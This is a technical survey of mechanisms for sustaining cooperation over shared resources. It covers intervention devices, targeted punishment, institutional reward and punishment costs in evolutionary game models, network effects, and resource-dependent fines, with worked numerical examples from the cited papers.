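With five users, the device takes 4 units for every unit they take above the optimal total of 60, up to its maximum capacity. It takes nothing if their total is 60 or less. If one user takes 13 while the others take 12 each, the device takes 4. This leaves 55 units, so the user earns 13 × 55 = 715 instead of 12 × 60 = 720. In general, a user who takes x ≥ 12 while the others take 12 each earns x(120 − 5x) until the device reaches its capacity, and this is highest at x = 12.

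The device can make restraint worthwhile without being able to ruin the resource. If it can take m units, a user's best large deviation earns ((72 − m)/2)², which is at most 720 when m is at least 18.3. For n users, Park and van der Schaar give the minimum m as (√n − 1)²K/(2n), which approaches K/2 as n grows. A weaker device still reduces overuse but cannot get users to the optimum.

The manager could also use the full threat against any deviation, however small, but the affine rule does less harm when someone makes a mistake. If one user takes 13 units by accident, the other four earn 660 each under the affine rule, compared with 488 each if the device takes 18.3 units. Even the affine rule hurts these four users, who would have earned 708 each with no device. Restraint is an equilibrium under the affine rule but not a dominant choice. If the other four users take 20 units each, a strong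 enough device takes everything left, and the user who held back earns nothing.

The device never has to act if it observes use accurately, has enough capacity and faces users who understand the rule and make no mistakes. With noisy observations, however, it must sometimes punish users who have done nothing wrong. Park and van der Schaar illustrate this with two users who choose between a low level of use, 1, and a high level, 1.19. The device sees only whether service quality is good (5) or poor (1). It can shut down the service when quality is poor, but quality is sometimes poor even when both users hold back. Their formulas give these average payoffs:

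| Chance of good quality when both hold back | No intervention | Best intervention | Both hold back, no intervention needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.60 |
| 94% | 4.28 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| 96% | 4.28 | 4.81 | 4.84 |

At 96%, the device shuts down the service about 80% of the time when quality is poor, so shutdowns occur in about 3% of all rounds even though both users are holding back. At 94%, the manager can't get both users to hold back all the time, and under the best rule each user chooses at random between low and high use. At 90%, poor quality is such weak evidence of how the users behaved that the manager does best to leave the device off.

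Park and van der Schaar argue that intervention needs less information than pricing. A manager can measure how an intervention device affects data rates, but to set a price, the manager must also know how much users value money relative to data. Users also can't avoid the device while using the network.

The same incentive can work without damaging the resource. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator who gives each player a belief, called a conjecture, about how the others will respond to its choice. In one version, the coordinator also pays or charges each player the difference between what it would earn if the conjecture were true and what it really earns. Suppose the coordinator tells each of the five users that the others will take exactly as much as it does. A user who takes x then receives x(120 − 5x),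 as under the affine rule, but now regardless of what the others do, so 12 is the dominant choice. If one user takes 13 and the others take 12, the coordinator collects 52 from that user and spends 48 to bring the other four back up to 720 each. In this game, the money collected always covers the money paid out.

Morri and colleagues then drop the payments and require only that the conjectures be correct at the outcome the coordinator wants. This is cheaper but more fragile, because a user who tried 13 units would earn 767 instead of the predicted 715 and discover that the others had not reacted.

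### Punishing a few defectors at a time

The schemes so far assume that a designer can reward or punish every user at once. If almost everyone is defecting, a few punishers may not be able to punish them all. *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment* (Johnson, 2015) models 200 players ranked by their reluctance to cooperate. The first slightly prefers cooperating, the second is indifferent, and reluctance then rises in equal steps to 1 for the last player. Each cooperator can impose a total penalty of π, and the cooperators divide their combined penalties equally among the defectors they hold at fault.

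Suppose there are 10 cooperators and π is 0.1, so they can impose a total penalty of 1. If they spread it evenly over the 190 defectors, each faces a penalty of about 0.005. This is less than the 11th player's reluctance of 0.045, so that player continues to defect, as does everyone further down the line. If the cooperators instead direct the whole penalty at the 11th player, it is more than 20 times the amount needed to make that player switch. The 11 cooperators then target the 12th player.

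Under this rule, which Johnson calls the single-file strategy, a defector is at fault only if the player immediately ahead in the ranking is cooperating. For players who always choose the higher payoff, his formula implies that cooperation can spread from the first player to all 200 if π is about 0.01. If the cooperators punish all defectors equally, π must be about 0.87. Once everyone is cooperating, a low π is enough under either approach, because all the other players would punish a single defector.

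Johnson's simulated players sometimes choose the lower payoff, and a single lapse can interrupt the line. He therefore also tests a strategy that uses groups of 10 and holds a group's defectors at fault once 80% of the group ahead is cooperating. Starting from universal defection, the single-file strategy failed to establish cooperation in about 12% of the range of conditions he tested, even though cooperation would have lasted there once established. The groups strategy failed in a little over 3% and was usually faster.

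Punishing only one defector may seem unfair. Johnson suggests that people may object less if the order of punishment reflects real differences between players, such as countries' wealth or emissions. His model assumes that punishing has no cost, so the earlier problem of who bears the cost does not arise. A designer with a small enforcement budget could use the same strategy without relying on volunteers by announcing which boats it will inspect first.

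### What the designer has to observe

| Method | What the designer must observe | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tax with refund | Each user's take | How use affects everyone's payoffs |
| Share in the group's earnings | The group's total earnings | How large a share is needed |
| Promised payments | Each user's action | The most each user could gain by deviating |
| Affine intervention rule | The total take | The optimal total and the number of users |
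| Targeted punishment | Who is cooperating | Roughly who is most willing to cooperate |

The affine rule punishes everyone, so the designer doesn't need to identify the user who took too much. It therefore suits a resource where the designer can measure the overall level but not individual use. Targeted punishment needs information about individuals, but that information doesn't have to be fully accurate. Both of Johnson's strategies still worked well when he misplaced a quarter of the players in the ranking.

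A designer who doesn't know the users' payoffs has a harder task. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player may be in either of two situations, and the designer sees the player's action but not the situation. To get the right action in both, the designer must promise at least 7 more for action U than for action D in the first situation, and at least 1 more for D than for U in the second. No set of promises meets both requirements, however much the designer is willing to spend.

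Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such private information. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) introduces it with an example from the economist Eric Maskin. A parent wants to divide a cake between two children who may disagree about which pieces are equal. If one child cuts and the other chooses, both get a piece they consider fair, and the parent does not need to know how either sees the cake. A tax on use has a little of this advantage, since users who value the resource more can take more and pay for it without reporting anything. But the right rate depends on how much the extra use harms everyone else, and if the designer has to ask users about that harm, they have a reason to exaggerate it.

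## What does it cost to keep a population cooperating?

In the previous section, a designer who relied on promised payments had to give each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma 1 per round indefinitely. That price applies when users work out their best choice every time. It can be much lower when users copy one another, because once they all cooperate, they have no defector to copy, and the designer can stop paying until somebody tries defecting again. Han and Tran-Thanh calculate how much a designer has to spend on such a population and when the payments can stop.

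### Rewards with a cutoff

The model has N users, and every pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. At each step, one user may copy another's strategy, with a probability that the Fermi rule sets from their average payoffs. The designer adds a reward θ to every cooperator's payoff when there are at most t cooperators, and adds nothing when there are more. As before, users experiment with the other strategy so rarely that the population is unanimous again before the next experiment. Defection lowers other users' payoffs, but the model has no resource stock to deplete. It therefore doesn't address how incentives should vary as a resource changes, which is the subject of the next section.

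The state of the population is the number of cooperators, k, which changes by at most one per step. The process is a Markov chain, meaning that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state. Let d be a cooperator's payoff, including any reward, minus a defector's payoff. A rise and a fall in k both require a comparison between a cooperator and a defector, so their chances differ only in the copying probabilities:

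chance of a rise / chance of a fall = (1 + e^(βd)) / (1 + e^(−βd)) = e^(βd)

A lone cooperator takes over if k climbs from 1 to N, and a lone defector takes over if k falls from N − 1 to 0. The first probability divided by the second equals the product of the ratios above over all N − 1 mixed states. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the reward counts in t of the states, so

lone cooperator's chance / lone defector's chance = e^(β(tθ − D))

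D = N(T + P − R − S)/2 + R − P

Here D is the defectors' advantage without rewards, added up over all the mixed states. Because the population is nearly always unanimous, the long-run share of cooperation is the share of time in which everyone cooperates. For that share to be at least ω, the rewards must satisfy

tθ ≥ D + (1/β) ln(ω/(1 − ω)).

With the standard payoffs (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1) and 100 users, a defector earns 101/99, or about 1.02, more than a cooperator in every mixed state. The advantage is slightly above 1 because a defector has one more cooperator to play against than a cooperator does. Over 99 mixed states it adds up to D = 101. At a selection intensity of 0.1, the condition becomes:

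| Long-run cooperation | tθ needed | Smallest t at θ = 1 | Smallest t at θ = 5 | Smallest t at θ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97 | 97 | 20 | 3 |
| 50% | 101 | Impossible | 21 | 3 |
| 90% | 123 | Impossible | 25 | 4 |
| 99% | 147 | Impossible | 30 | 4 |

A reward of 1 is too small to reach 50% cooperation. The cutoff t can't exceed 99, and even at 99, when the designer pays in every mixed state, users cooperate only 45% of the time. Larger rewards reach 99% cooperation with a low cutoff. Since the condition depends only on tθ, the product of the cutoff and the reward, a few large rewards and many small ones can produce the same level of cooperation at very different costs.

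### Why stopping early is expensive

The expected cost is what the designer pays in each state, multiplied by the expected number of steps the population spends there:

expected cost = ½ Σ (vₖ + wₖ)kθ, for k from 1 to t

Here vₖ is the expected number of steps the population spends with k cooperators after a lone cooperator appears among defectors, and wₖ is the corresponding number after a lone defector appears among cooperators. Han and Tran-Thanh obtain both by inverting the matrix I − U, where U holds the transition probabilities between mixed states. The factor ½ reflects their assumption that lone cooperators and lone defectors appear equally often.

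For 100 users and a selection intensity of 0.1, the formula gives these costs per experiment, in units of payoff:

| Reward θ | Cutoff t | Long-run cooperation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 99.7% | 379,000,000 |
| 40 | 90 | Almost 100% | 847,000 |
| 5 | 30 | 99.3% | 8,640,000 |
| 5 | 50 | Almost 100% | 1,610,000 |
| 5 | 91 | Almost 100% | 173,000 |
| 5 | 99 (no cutoff) | Almost 100% | 239,000 |
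| 1.55 | 95 | 99% | 64,000 |
| 1.48 | 99 (no cutoff) | 99% | 77,000 |

At θ = 5, the lowest cutoff that reaches 99% is 30 cooperators, and it costs 50 times as much as a cutoff of 91. With 30 or fewer cooperators, the designer pays the reward and about 60% of changes add a cooperator. Above 30, the reward stops and only 47% do, so the number of cooperators tends to fall back to 30, where the designer starts paying again. It can stay near 30 for a very long time before cooperation spreads by chance to the remaining 70 users.

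Paying until everyone cooperates is also wasteful. With 99 cooperators and one defector, the number of cooperators changes only about once in 101 steps, and the designer pays 99 × 5 = 495 at every step. A designer who stops at 91 cooperators avoids these last payments, which are the largest. Without rewards, the number of cooperators is slightly more likely to fall than to rise, but it often still reaches 100 by chance. Han and Tran-Thanh conclude that cooperators can maintain themselves once they make up about 90% of the population.

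The size of the reward matters as much as the cutoff. At θ = 5, the designer pays for nearly perfect cooperation. If 99% cooperation is enough, a reward of 1.55 with a cutoff of 95 costs little more than a third as much.

In an earlier version of the model, Han, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2015) gave the designer a fixed budget per step, shared among all current cooperators. *The Cost of Interference in Evolving Multiagent Systems* reports that the cheapest cutoff is 91 with a budget of 100, and 97 with a budget of 50. When 97 cooperators share a budget of 50, each receives only about 0.52, half the gain from defecting. Paying them is still worthwhile because it slows the return of defection, which would force the designer to start over.

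### Users who respond strongly to payoffs

Stopping payments early works only if chance can take the population the last few steps to full cooperation. Han and Tran-Thanh find that an intermediate cutoff is cheapest at selection intensities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but at an intensity of 1 the designer does best to pay whenever the population contains both cooperators and defectors.

When only one defector is left, at an intensity of 0.1 and θ = 5, the next change eliminates that defector with a probability of 60% if the designer pays and 47% if it doesn't. At an intensity of 1, the probabilities are 98% and 26%. Unrewarded cooperators at that intensity almost never advance nine steps in a row. By the same cost formula, a designer who always pays spends about 157,000 per experiment, while one who stops at 91 cooperators spends about 26 million.

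*Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) analyses an extreme case in which the population starts as all defectors and the designer pays a reward only when there is exactly one cooperator. If the reward exceeds the defectors' advantage, the expected cost grows without limit as selection intensifies, because one cooperator always becomes two, the two lose the reward and fall back to one, and the designer has to pay again.

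When the designer pays in every mixed state, stronger selection makes cooperation cheaper. For 100 users and a target of 99%, the smallest sufficient reward and its expected cost are:

| Selection intensity β | Reward θ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.66 | 295,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 77,000 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 55,000 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 53,000 |

A reward just above 1.02 is enough to change users' behaviour if they notice even small differences in payoffs, but the designer has to offer much more if they barely notice them. A designer therefore needs an estimate of this sensitivity, β, before setting a budget. Duong and Han (2021) note in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* that researchers can estimate β from behavioural experiments.

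### When a larger reward costs less

The smallest sufficient reward isn't always the cheapest. In the last row of the table, raising the reward from 1.02 to 1.27 would lower the expected cost from 53,000 to about 42,000 and bring cooperation close to 100%. At a reward of about 1.02, cooperators and defectors earn almost the same, so even very sensitive users have little reason to switch. The numbers of cooperators and defectors drift back and forth while the designer keeps paying. A slightly larger reward gives users a clear reason to cooperate, so the payments end sooner.

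Duong and Han prove that below a critical selection intensity, the expected cost always rises with the reward, so the designer should pay the minimum. Above it, the cost rises, falls and then rises again as the reward grows, so the designer has to compare the minimum reward with the one at the bottom of the dip. They call this change a phase transition. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator pays 1 to give the other player 1.8, the critical value is 5.752 for three users and 3.039 for 50. Both are high, since even at 3.039 a user copies someone who earns 1 more about 95% of the time.

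In their three-user example, at an intensity of 10, the best reward depends on the target level of cooperation. The smallest reward that achieves 25% cooperation is 1.85, which costs 23.6, less than the 25.6 at the bottom of the dip. The smallest that achieves 70% is 1.94, which costs 26.4. The designer does better to offer 2.16, which costs 25.6 and raises cooperation to 99%, according to the formula for the long-run share.

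A cutoff can remove the dip in cost. In 2024, Duong, Durbac and Han plotted the cost for populations of three and four users, and a larger reward lowered it only when the designer paid in every mixed state. They conjecture that larger populations have a critical cutoff below which a larger reward always costs more, but have not proved it.

### Rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors

A designer can also lower the payoff of every defector by θ. Duong and Han assume that this costs the designer θ per defector, just as a reward costs θ per cooperator. The reward and the punishment change the payoff difference by the same amount, so they lead to the same long-run cooperation. Duong and Han prove that rewards are cheaper when θ is below the defectors' advantage, and punishments are cheaper when it is above.

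If punishing one user costs the same as rewarding one, a designer who wants most users to cooperate should always prefer punishment to reward. Every target over 50% cooperation requires an incentive larger than the defectors' advantage. With an incentive that large, cooperators are usually the majority, so the designer has few defectors to punish. With an incentive smaller than the advantage, defectors are the majority most of the time, so there are few cooperators to reward.

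Combining rewards and punishments is cheaper than using either alone. The designer rewards cooperators while they are the minority, then switches to punishing defectors once cooperators become the majority, and so never pays to reward or punish more than half of the population. If punishing a user costs half as much as rewarding one, the designer should switch earlier, when a third of users cooperate.

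How much the designer saves depends on which experiments it has to deal with. The calculations so far count lone cooperators and lone defectors equally. But a population that cooperates 99% of the time will mostly produce lone defectors. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) weight the two cases by their long-run frequency in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*. For 100 users, a selection intensity of 0.1 and a target of 99%, the two ways of counting give these expected costs:

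| Scheme | Both experiments equally common | Weighted by long-run frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward all cooperators | 77,000 | 93,000 |
| Reward cooperators up to a cutoff of 95 | 64,000 | 63,000 |
| Punish all defectors | 75,000 | 9,700 |
| Reward first, then punish | 20,000 | 7,900 |

With equal weights, which suit a designer who has yet to establish cooperation, punishment costs almost as much as reward, because a designer who starts from a population of defectors has to punish nearly everyone. With long-run weights, which suit a designer who has to maintain cooperation, punishment costs about a tenth as much as reward. The gap widens under very strong selection. A lone defector then lasts about N²/(N − 1) steps before copying a cooperator, and at each step the designer pays either N − 1 rewards or one punishment, so reward costs N − 1 times as much.

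At each step, 100 cooperating users earn a total of 100, and 100 defectors earn nothing. If a new experiment occurred every 10,000 steps, rewarding all cooperators would cost an average of 9.3 per step, and punishing defectors would cost about 1. Both are far below the 100 per round that the designer paid in the previous section. The saving depends on users who only copy others. Users who could calculate would notice that the rewards stop once everyone cooperates and would start defecting again.

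The comparison also leaves out the harm to punished users. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) use similar cost models but make users' total welfare the goal, which a later section discusses.

### Games with a weaker temptation

The results so far concern games in which defectors have the same advantage however many users cooperate. The 2025 paper covers games in which the advantage varies. What matters for the long-run share is then its average over all the mixed states. The table below applies this to three of the games in the paper, with ten users:

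| Game | Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Reward needed for 50% cooperation | Cost of a larger reward under strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 0, 4, 1 | 1.78 | Rises, falls, then rises again |
| Hawk and Dove | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 0.22 | Rises steadily |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 0.22 | Rises to a peak, drops sharply, then levels off |

In Hawk and Dove, cooperating is the better choice when others defect. This can happen when a depleted resource is able to recover without a designer. Cooperators and defectors tend to coexist, so the designer keeps paying for a mixed population, and larger rewards only raise the cost. In Stag Hunt, people do better by cooperating when others cooperate too, so once the designer has helped cooperators become the majority, they need little further support.

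The 2025 paper also studies a game that researchers often use for climate policy. Twenty users play in random groups of five. Each starts with 1 and can contribute 0.1. If fewer than two members of a group contribute, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses what they have left. The dip in the cost curve becomes more pronounced as r rises. Duong and colleagues attribute this to the threat of collective loss, which strengthens cooperation and so adds to the effect of the incentive.

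All these calculations assume that the designer knows the exact number of cooperators at every step and pays nothing for the information. They also assume that any user can meet and copy any other.

### Local and population-wide rewards on a grid

Most users can observe only a few others. *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) models 10,000 users on a square grid. Each user plays with four neighbours, then copies the neighbour with the highest total score. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns 1.8. Neither earns anything from a defecting neighbour. Half of the users start as cooperators.

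Under the population-wide rule, the designer rewards all cooperators whenever their share of the population is at or below a cutoff. With cutoffs of 25%, 50% and 75%, the population cycled. Rewards raised cooperation above the cutoff and then stopped, so defection returned until the rewards started again. High levels of cooperation required a cutoff above about 85%, and full cooperation generally required one close to 100%. This agrees with the results for well-mixed populations, because always copying the highest scorer is an extreme form of strong selection.

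The local rule instead rewards a cooperator according to how many of its neighbours cooperate. When the designer rewarded only cooperators with at most two cooperating neighbours, the population settled into a mixture of cooperators and defectors that needed payments in every generation. When the designer also rewarded those with three, every cooperator next to a defector received a reward, and cooperation quickly spread to everyone. Payments could then stop for good, because players in these simulations never try a strategy at random.

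The reward has to raise a cooperator's earnings above those of a defector surrounded by four cooperators, who earns 4 × 1.8 = 7.2. Each of those cooperators earns 3 from its other neighbours, so if the designer always rewards every cooperator, any reward above 4.2 makes the defector switch. Under the local rule, the population can get stuck in a repeating pattern in which some cooperators next to such a defector have only two cooperating neighbours, so the reward has to be at least 5.2. Rewarding all cooperators is cheaper when the reward is between 4.2 and 5.2.

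Above 5.2, the local rule costs much less. As defectors disappear, fewer cooperators have a defector next to them, so spending falls over time. Under the population-wide rule, spending rises until the last defector is gone. Han, Lynch and colleagues also ran a version in which users sometimes copy a lower scorer. A reward of 3 was then enough for full cooperation, at a total cost of 220,000 under the local rule and 2.1 million under the population-wide rule.

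A designer who knows users' scores as well as their actions can pay each cooperator just enough to outscore its best-scoring defecting neighbour, and can pay a little more where the extra would persuade a defector to cooperate. Both refinements were only slightly cheaper than the local rule, so a designer who had to pay for the extra information might not recover the expense.

### Networks with highly connected users

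On a grid everyone has four neighbours, but in a scale-free network most users have a few connections and a small number, called hubs, have very many. In *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019) tested the same game on scale-free networks of 5,000 users with an average of four connections each. They compared networks that have few triangles, or groups of three users who are all connected to each other, with networks that have many.

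| | Few triangles | Many triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Without a designer | Mostly cooperative, with defectors surviving around poorly connected users | Depends heavily on whether the hubs start as cooperators |
| Small reward to all cooperators | Slight improvement if the cutoff is above 90% | Quick spread to full cooperation |
| Medium reward to all cooperators | Can reduce cooperation | Full cooperation, at unnecessary cost |
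| Reward to hubs only | Little or no improvement | Mixed results |

When the network has many triangles (groups of three users who are all connected to each other), even a small reward is enough to stop a decline in cooperation at any point, and the designer gains little by continuing to pay after more than half of the users cooperate. When there are few triangles, a medium reward can help cooperators persist next to defectors without persuading the defectors to switch. The defectors keep earning from these cooperators, and the level of cooperation rises and falls instead of settling. In one simulation, a reward of 5 with a cutoff of 80% had this effect.

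Hubs make rewards less effective because each user's score is the sum of its payoffs from all its neighbours. A defector with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 90, compared with a maximum of 7.2 on the grid. A cooperator with two neighbours would still score lower than that defector after receiving a reward of 5. Cimpeanu and colleagues report that improving cooperation in a network with few triangles often takes rewards orders of magnitude larger than on a grid, or payments to nearly every cooperator.

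The measured harm is partly a result of stopping the simulations after 75 generations. In longer runs, many of the cycling networks reached full cooperation after about 250 generations, but by then the designer had spent a prohibitive amount. The eventual cooperation may therefore not matter to a designer with a limited budget.

In networks with few triangles, targeting hubs is a poor way to save money because the hubs are usually cooperating already. The remaining defectors are around poorly connected users, whom such a scheme ignores. The local rule can bring these networks to full cooperation if the designer gives generous rewards to nearly every cooperator who has a defecting neighbour. If the rewards are smaller or fewer cooperators qualify, the local rule reduces cooperation over a wider range of settings than any other scheme in the study. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*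 (2023) likewise finds that small rewards spread over many users can help defectors exploit cooperators.

For a designer who doesn't know how many triangles the network has, Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest applying the local rule but skipping cooperators with very few connections. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated the risk of reducing cooperation where triangles were rare and still worked where they were common, but it gave up some of the possible gains.

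### A constant incentive for every interaction

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reach a more optimistic conclusion about networks in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*. In their model, a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour b, and the designer rewards cooperation or punishes defection by μ in every interaction. Payoffs have only a weak influence on who copies whom. They derive the smallest incentive that makes cooperation spread when everyone has k neighbours. It depends on how users change strategy, as the following values for c = 1, b = 2 and k = 4 show:

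| How strategies spread | Smallest μ, general | Smallest μ, example | Cheapest μ, example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user compares itself with one neighbour | c | 1 | 2 |
| A user chooses among its own strategy and all its neighbours' | c − b/(k + 2) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| A user drops its strategy and takes one from its neighbours | c − b/k | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last two cases, cooperators get some benefit from the network because their neighbours tend to cooperate too, so the designer only has to provide the rest of the incentive they need.

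If we measure cost by the square of spending, as Wang and colleagues do, the cheapest incentive is constant and twice the smallest one that works. When μ is the incentive and m is the smallest sufficient one, cooperation spreads at a speed proportional to μ − m. The total cost is then proportional to μ²/(μ − m), which is lowest at μ = 2m. This holds at every level of cooperation, so the designer doesn't have to monitor the population to adjust the incentive. If the cost were simply the amount spent, it would be proportional to μ/(μ − m), which keeps falling as μ grows, so the designer would do best to pay as much as possible for the shortest possible time.

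As in well-mixed populations, punishment is cheaper than reward unless cooperators are very rare at the start. Raising cooperation from 50% to 99% costs about 18 times as much with reward as with punishment, according to the formulas.

Wang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the constant incentive also works on scale-free networks, where Cimpeanu and colleagues found that rewards could do harm. Two differences probably explain the disagreement. First, Wang and colleagues pay for each interaction, so a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours receives 50μ, while Cimpeanu and colleagues pay every eligible cooperator the same amount. Second, under weak selection, a hub's high score makes its neighbours only slightly more likely to copy it, whereas users who always copy the highest scorer will follow a defecting hub every time.

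## Should incentives be applied when the resource is plentiful or scarce?

The rewards in the previous section depended on how many users cooperated, regardless of how much of the resource was left. A designer can also make an incentive depend on the state of the resource, for example by fining overuse only while fish are abundant, or only once they have become scarce. Cao, Hua and Liu (2026) compare these two policies in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* and conclude that a designer should act while the resource is still in good condition. Earlier feedback models seem to support the opposite policy, because the payoffs near depletion determine whether the resource collapses in those models.

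### A fine that changes with the resource

Cao and colleagues use the feedback equations described earlier, where n is the resource level. They assume a Prisoner's Dilemma at every resource level, so without a designer everyone ends up defecting and the resource runs out. The designer subtracts a fine F from defectors' payoffs in either the plentiful state or the depleted one. Because payoffs change gradually between the two states as n changes, a defector pays nF under the first policy, which shrinks as the resource runs out, and (1 − n)F under the second, which shrinks as the resource recovers.

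In one set of examples, a user who defects against a cooperator gains 1.5 in either state. Defecting against a defector gains 1 in the plentiful state and 0.5 in the depleted one. Cooperators restore the resource at a fifth of the rate at which defectors deplete it, so 83% of users must cooperate to hold it steady. The formulas from Cao and colleagues then give these outcomes:

| Fine F | Fine in the plentiful state | Fine in the depleted state |
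|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Collapse | Collapse |
| 1 | Collapse | Half of users cooperate, but the resource still runs out |
| 1.45 | Collapse, or 90% cooperation and a full resource | 83% cooperation, resource at 8% |
| 2 | Collapse, or full cooperation and a full resource | 83% cooperation, resource at 32% |
| 5 | Collapse, or full cooperation and a full resource | 83% cooperation, resource at 72% |

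Where the table lists two outcomes, the starting point determines which one occurs. A fine above 1.5 in the plentiful state removes the advantage of defecting there, so full cooperation can sustain itself. But once the resource is depleted, the same fine falls to zero and defecting still has an advantage, so the fine can't restore the resource. In one simulation, a population that started with 35% cooperators and the resource at 30% collapsed, while one that started with 90% cooperators and the resource at 70% reached full cooperation and a full resource. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that few starting points lead to the good outcome.

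A larger fine can save the resource from a lower starting level. With 83% of users cooperating, a fine of 2 saves the resource only when it starts above 70% of its maximum, whereas a fine of 5 saves it when it starts above 27%.

In this example, a fine in the depleted state works from any mixed starting point if it exceeds 1.33. The resource never fills completely, though, because the fine shrinks as the resource recovers and some users go back to defecting. With modest fines the resource stays low, as Cao and colleagues emphasise, but by their formula a fine of 5 keeps it at 72%.

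### When a fine in scarcity causes cycles

With other payoffs, a fine in the depleted state can make the resource swing between recovery and ruin. Two more examples from Cao and colleagues differ only in how much a user gains by defecting:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted state, against a cooperator | 1.5 | 1 |
| Depleted state, against a defector | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Plentiful state, against a cooperator | 1 | 1.5 |
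| Plentiful state, against a defector | 1.5 | 1 |
| Result of a fine of 2 | Steady resource at 38% | Widening cycles |
| Result of a fine of 4 | Widening cycles | Steady resource at 67% |

The reversal follows from the earlier rule that a resource cycles when the product of the gains from following exceeds the product of the gains from leading. In the first example, a fine F in the depleted state makes the gain from leading an environmental movement F − 0.5 and the gain from following it F − 1.5. The product is then 1.5(F − 1.5) for following and F − 0.5 for leading, so the cycles start when F passes 3.5. In the second example, the product for following is larger until F passes 2.5, and only then do the cycles stop.

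A designer who sees the resource cycling therefore can't tell from the cycles alone whether to raise or lower the fine. If defecting gains more against defectors than against cooperators in both states, no fine in the depleted state will keep the resource steady, and Cao and colleagues suggest relying on users' reputations instead. They also assume that a fine takes effect at once, but real enforcement takes time to organise, which is a particular problem for a designer who waits until the resource is scarce.

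### Why the models seem to disagree

The survival condition from Weitz and colleagues depends only on the payoffs in the depleted state, and the new results for fines in scarcity match it exactly. If the designer subtracts F from both of a defector's payoffs in that state, the condition becomes 1.5 − F < 0.2(F − 0.5), so F must exceed 1.33, the same threshold as before.

The results differ because Weitz and colleagues assume that individuals always gain by defecting when the resource is plentiful, while Cao and colleagues let the designer change the payoffs in that state. Under the first assumption, the resource cannot stay full, and the outcome depends on the payoffs near depletion. Tilman and colleagues' analysis is consistent with both results. It shows that total depletion can last only if nobody gains by leading an "environmental movement", meaning being the first to show restraint when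 the resource is depleted. A fine in scarcity changes that incentive. Full restraint can last only if nobody gains by leading a "gold rush", meaning being the first to overuse a plentiful resource, and a fine in plenty changes that incentive.

A designer can apply incentives both when the resource is plentiful and when it is scarce. In the example with the first table, a fine above 1.5 at every resource level always makes cooperation the better choice, so any mixed population ends up with full cooperation and a full resource. Nobody pays the fine by then, but the designer must still be able to detect defectors. Timing matters mainly to a designer who can't enforce the rules all the time. They could protect a healthy resource by fining defectors when it is plentiful, but if it were already depleted, they would have to start with fines that apply when it is scarce.

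Cao and colleagues also assume that defecting remains profitable when there is nothing left to take. This is strange for a fishery, where overuse weakens the temptation to take more.

*Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models a resource whose users gain less from breaking the rules when the stock is low. Each law-abiding user takes an allowance proportional to the stock, and violators take 50% more. The gain from violating is 0.25 when the stock is full and falls towards zero as the stock does. Inspectors catch a violator with probability p and impose a fine β, so the expected fine is pβ whatever the stock. A constant fine therefore deters users most when the resource is scarce, without any special timing.

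Even so, the fine may not save the resource. In the model's main examples, the allowances add up to half of the stock per unit of time, and the stock settles at these levels:

| Natural growth rate of the stock | No fine | Expected fine of 0.025 | Expected fine of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Exhausted | Exhausted | Exhausted |
| 0.6 | Exhausted | 10% of maximum | 17% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

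In the top row, any fine eventually brings every user into compliance, but the stock still disappears because the allowance is too large. Chen and Szolnoki conclude that a manager must base allowances on the resource's growth rate as well as how much of it is left. Fines matter most at the intermediate growth rate, where the stock can support users who comply but not violators. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* (2023) shows that weak enforcement can also produce lasting cycles in a related model that adds predation.

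### Conserving more on average by letting the resource swing

A designer can cause cycles even when the resource would otherwise be steady. Paarporn and colleagues looked for the schedule of incentives that would conserve the most of a resource over 100 units of time, measured by the total of n², where n is the resource level. Their designer can raise or lower the payoff for mutual cooperation in the depleted state by up to 1. They prove that the best schedule always applies either the full bonus or the full penalty.

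In the test population, the resource settles at about 37% without a designer. A computer search that began with no incentives found a schedule with large fluctuations. A second search found a higher-scoring schedule by starting from a simple rule, which applies the full bonus for cooperation while the resource is growing (when more than 59% of users cooperate) and the full penalty on cooperation while it is declining. Penalising cooperation during a decline seems counterproductive, but like a push on a child's swing, it reinforces the existing movement and makes the next rise larger.

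The paper does not report a score for a constant bonus, but one can be calculated from its equations. The two steady scores below exclude the brief adjustment at the start.

| Schedule | Resource | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | Steady at about 37% | About 14 |
| Full bonus at all times | Steady at about 46% | About 21.5 |
| Search that began with no incentive | Large swings | 25.6 |
| Search that began with the switching rule | Large swings | 30.0 |

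The chosen score is higher for a resource that swings between high and low levels than for one that stays steady at the same average level. A resource that stays at 0.5 scores 0.25 per unit of time, while one that spends half its time at 1 and half at 0 scores 0.5.

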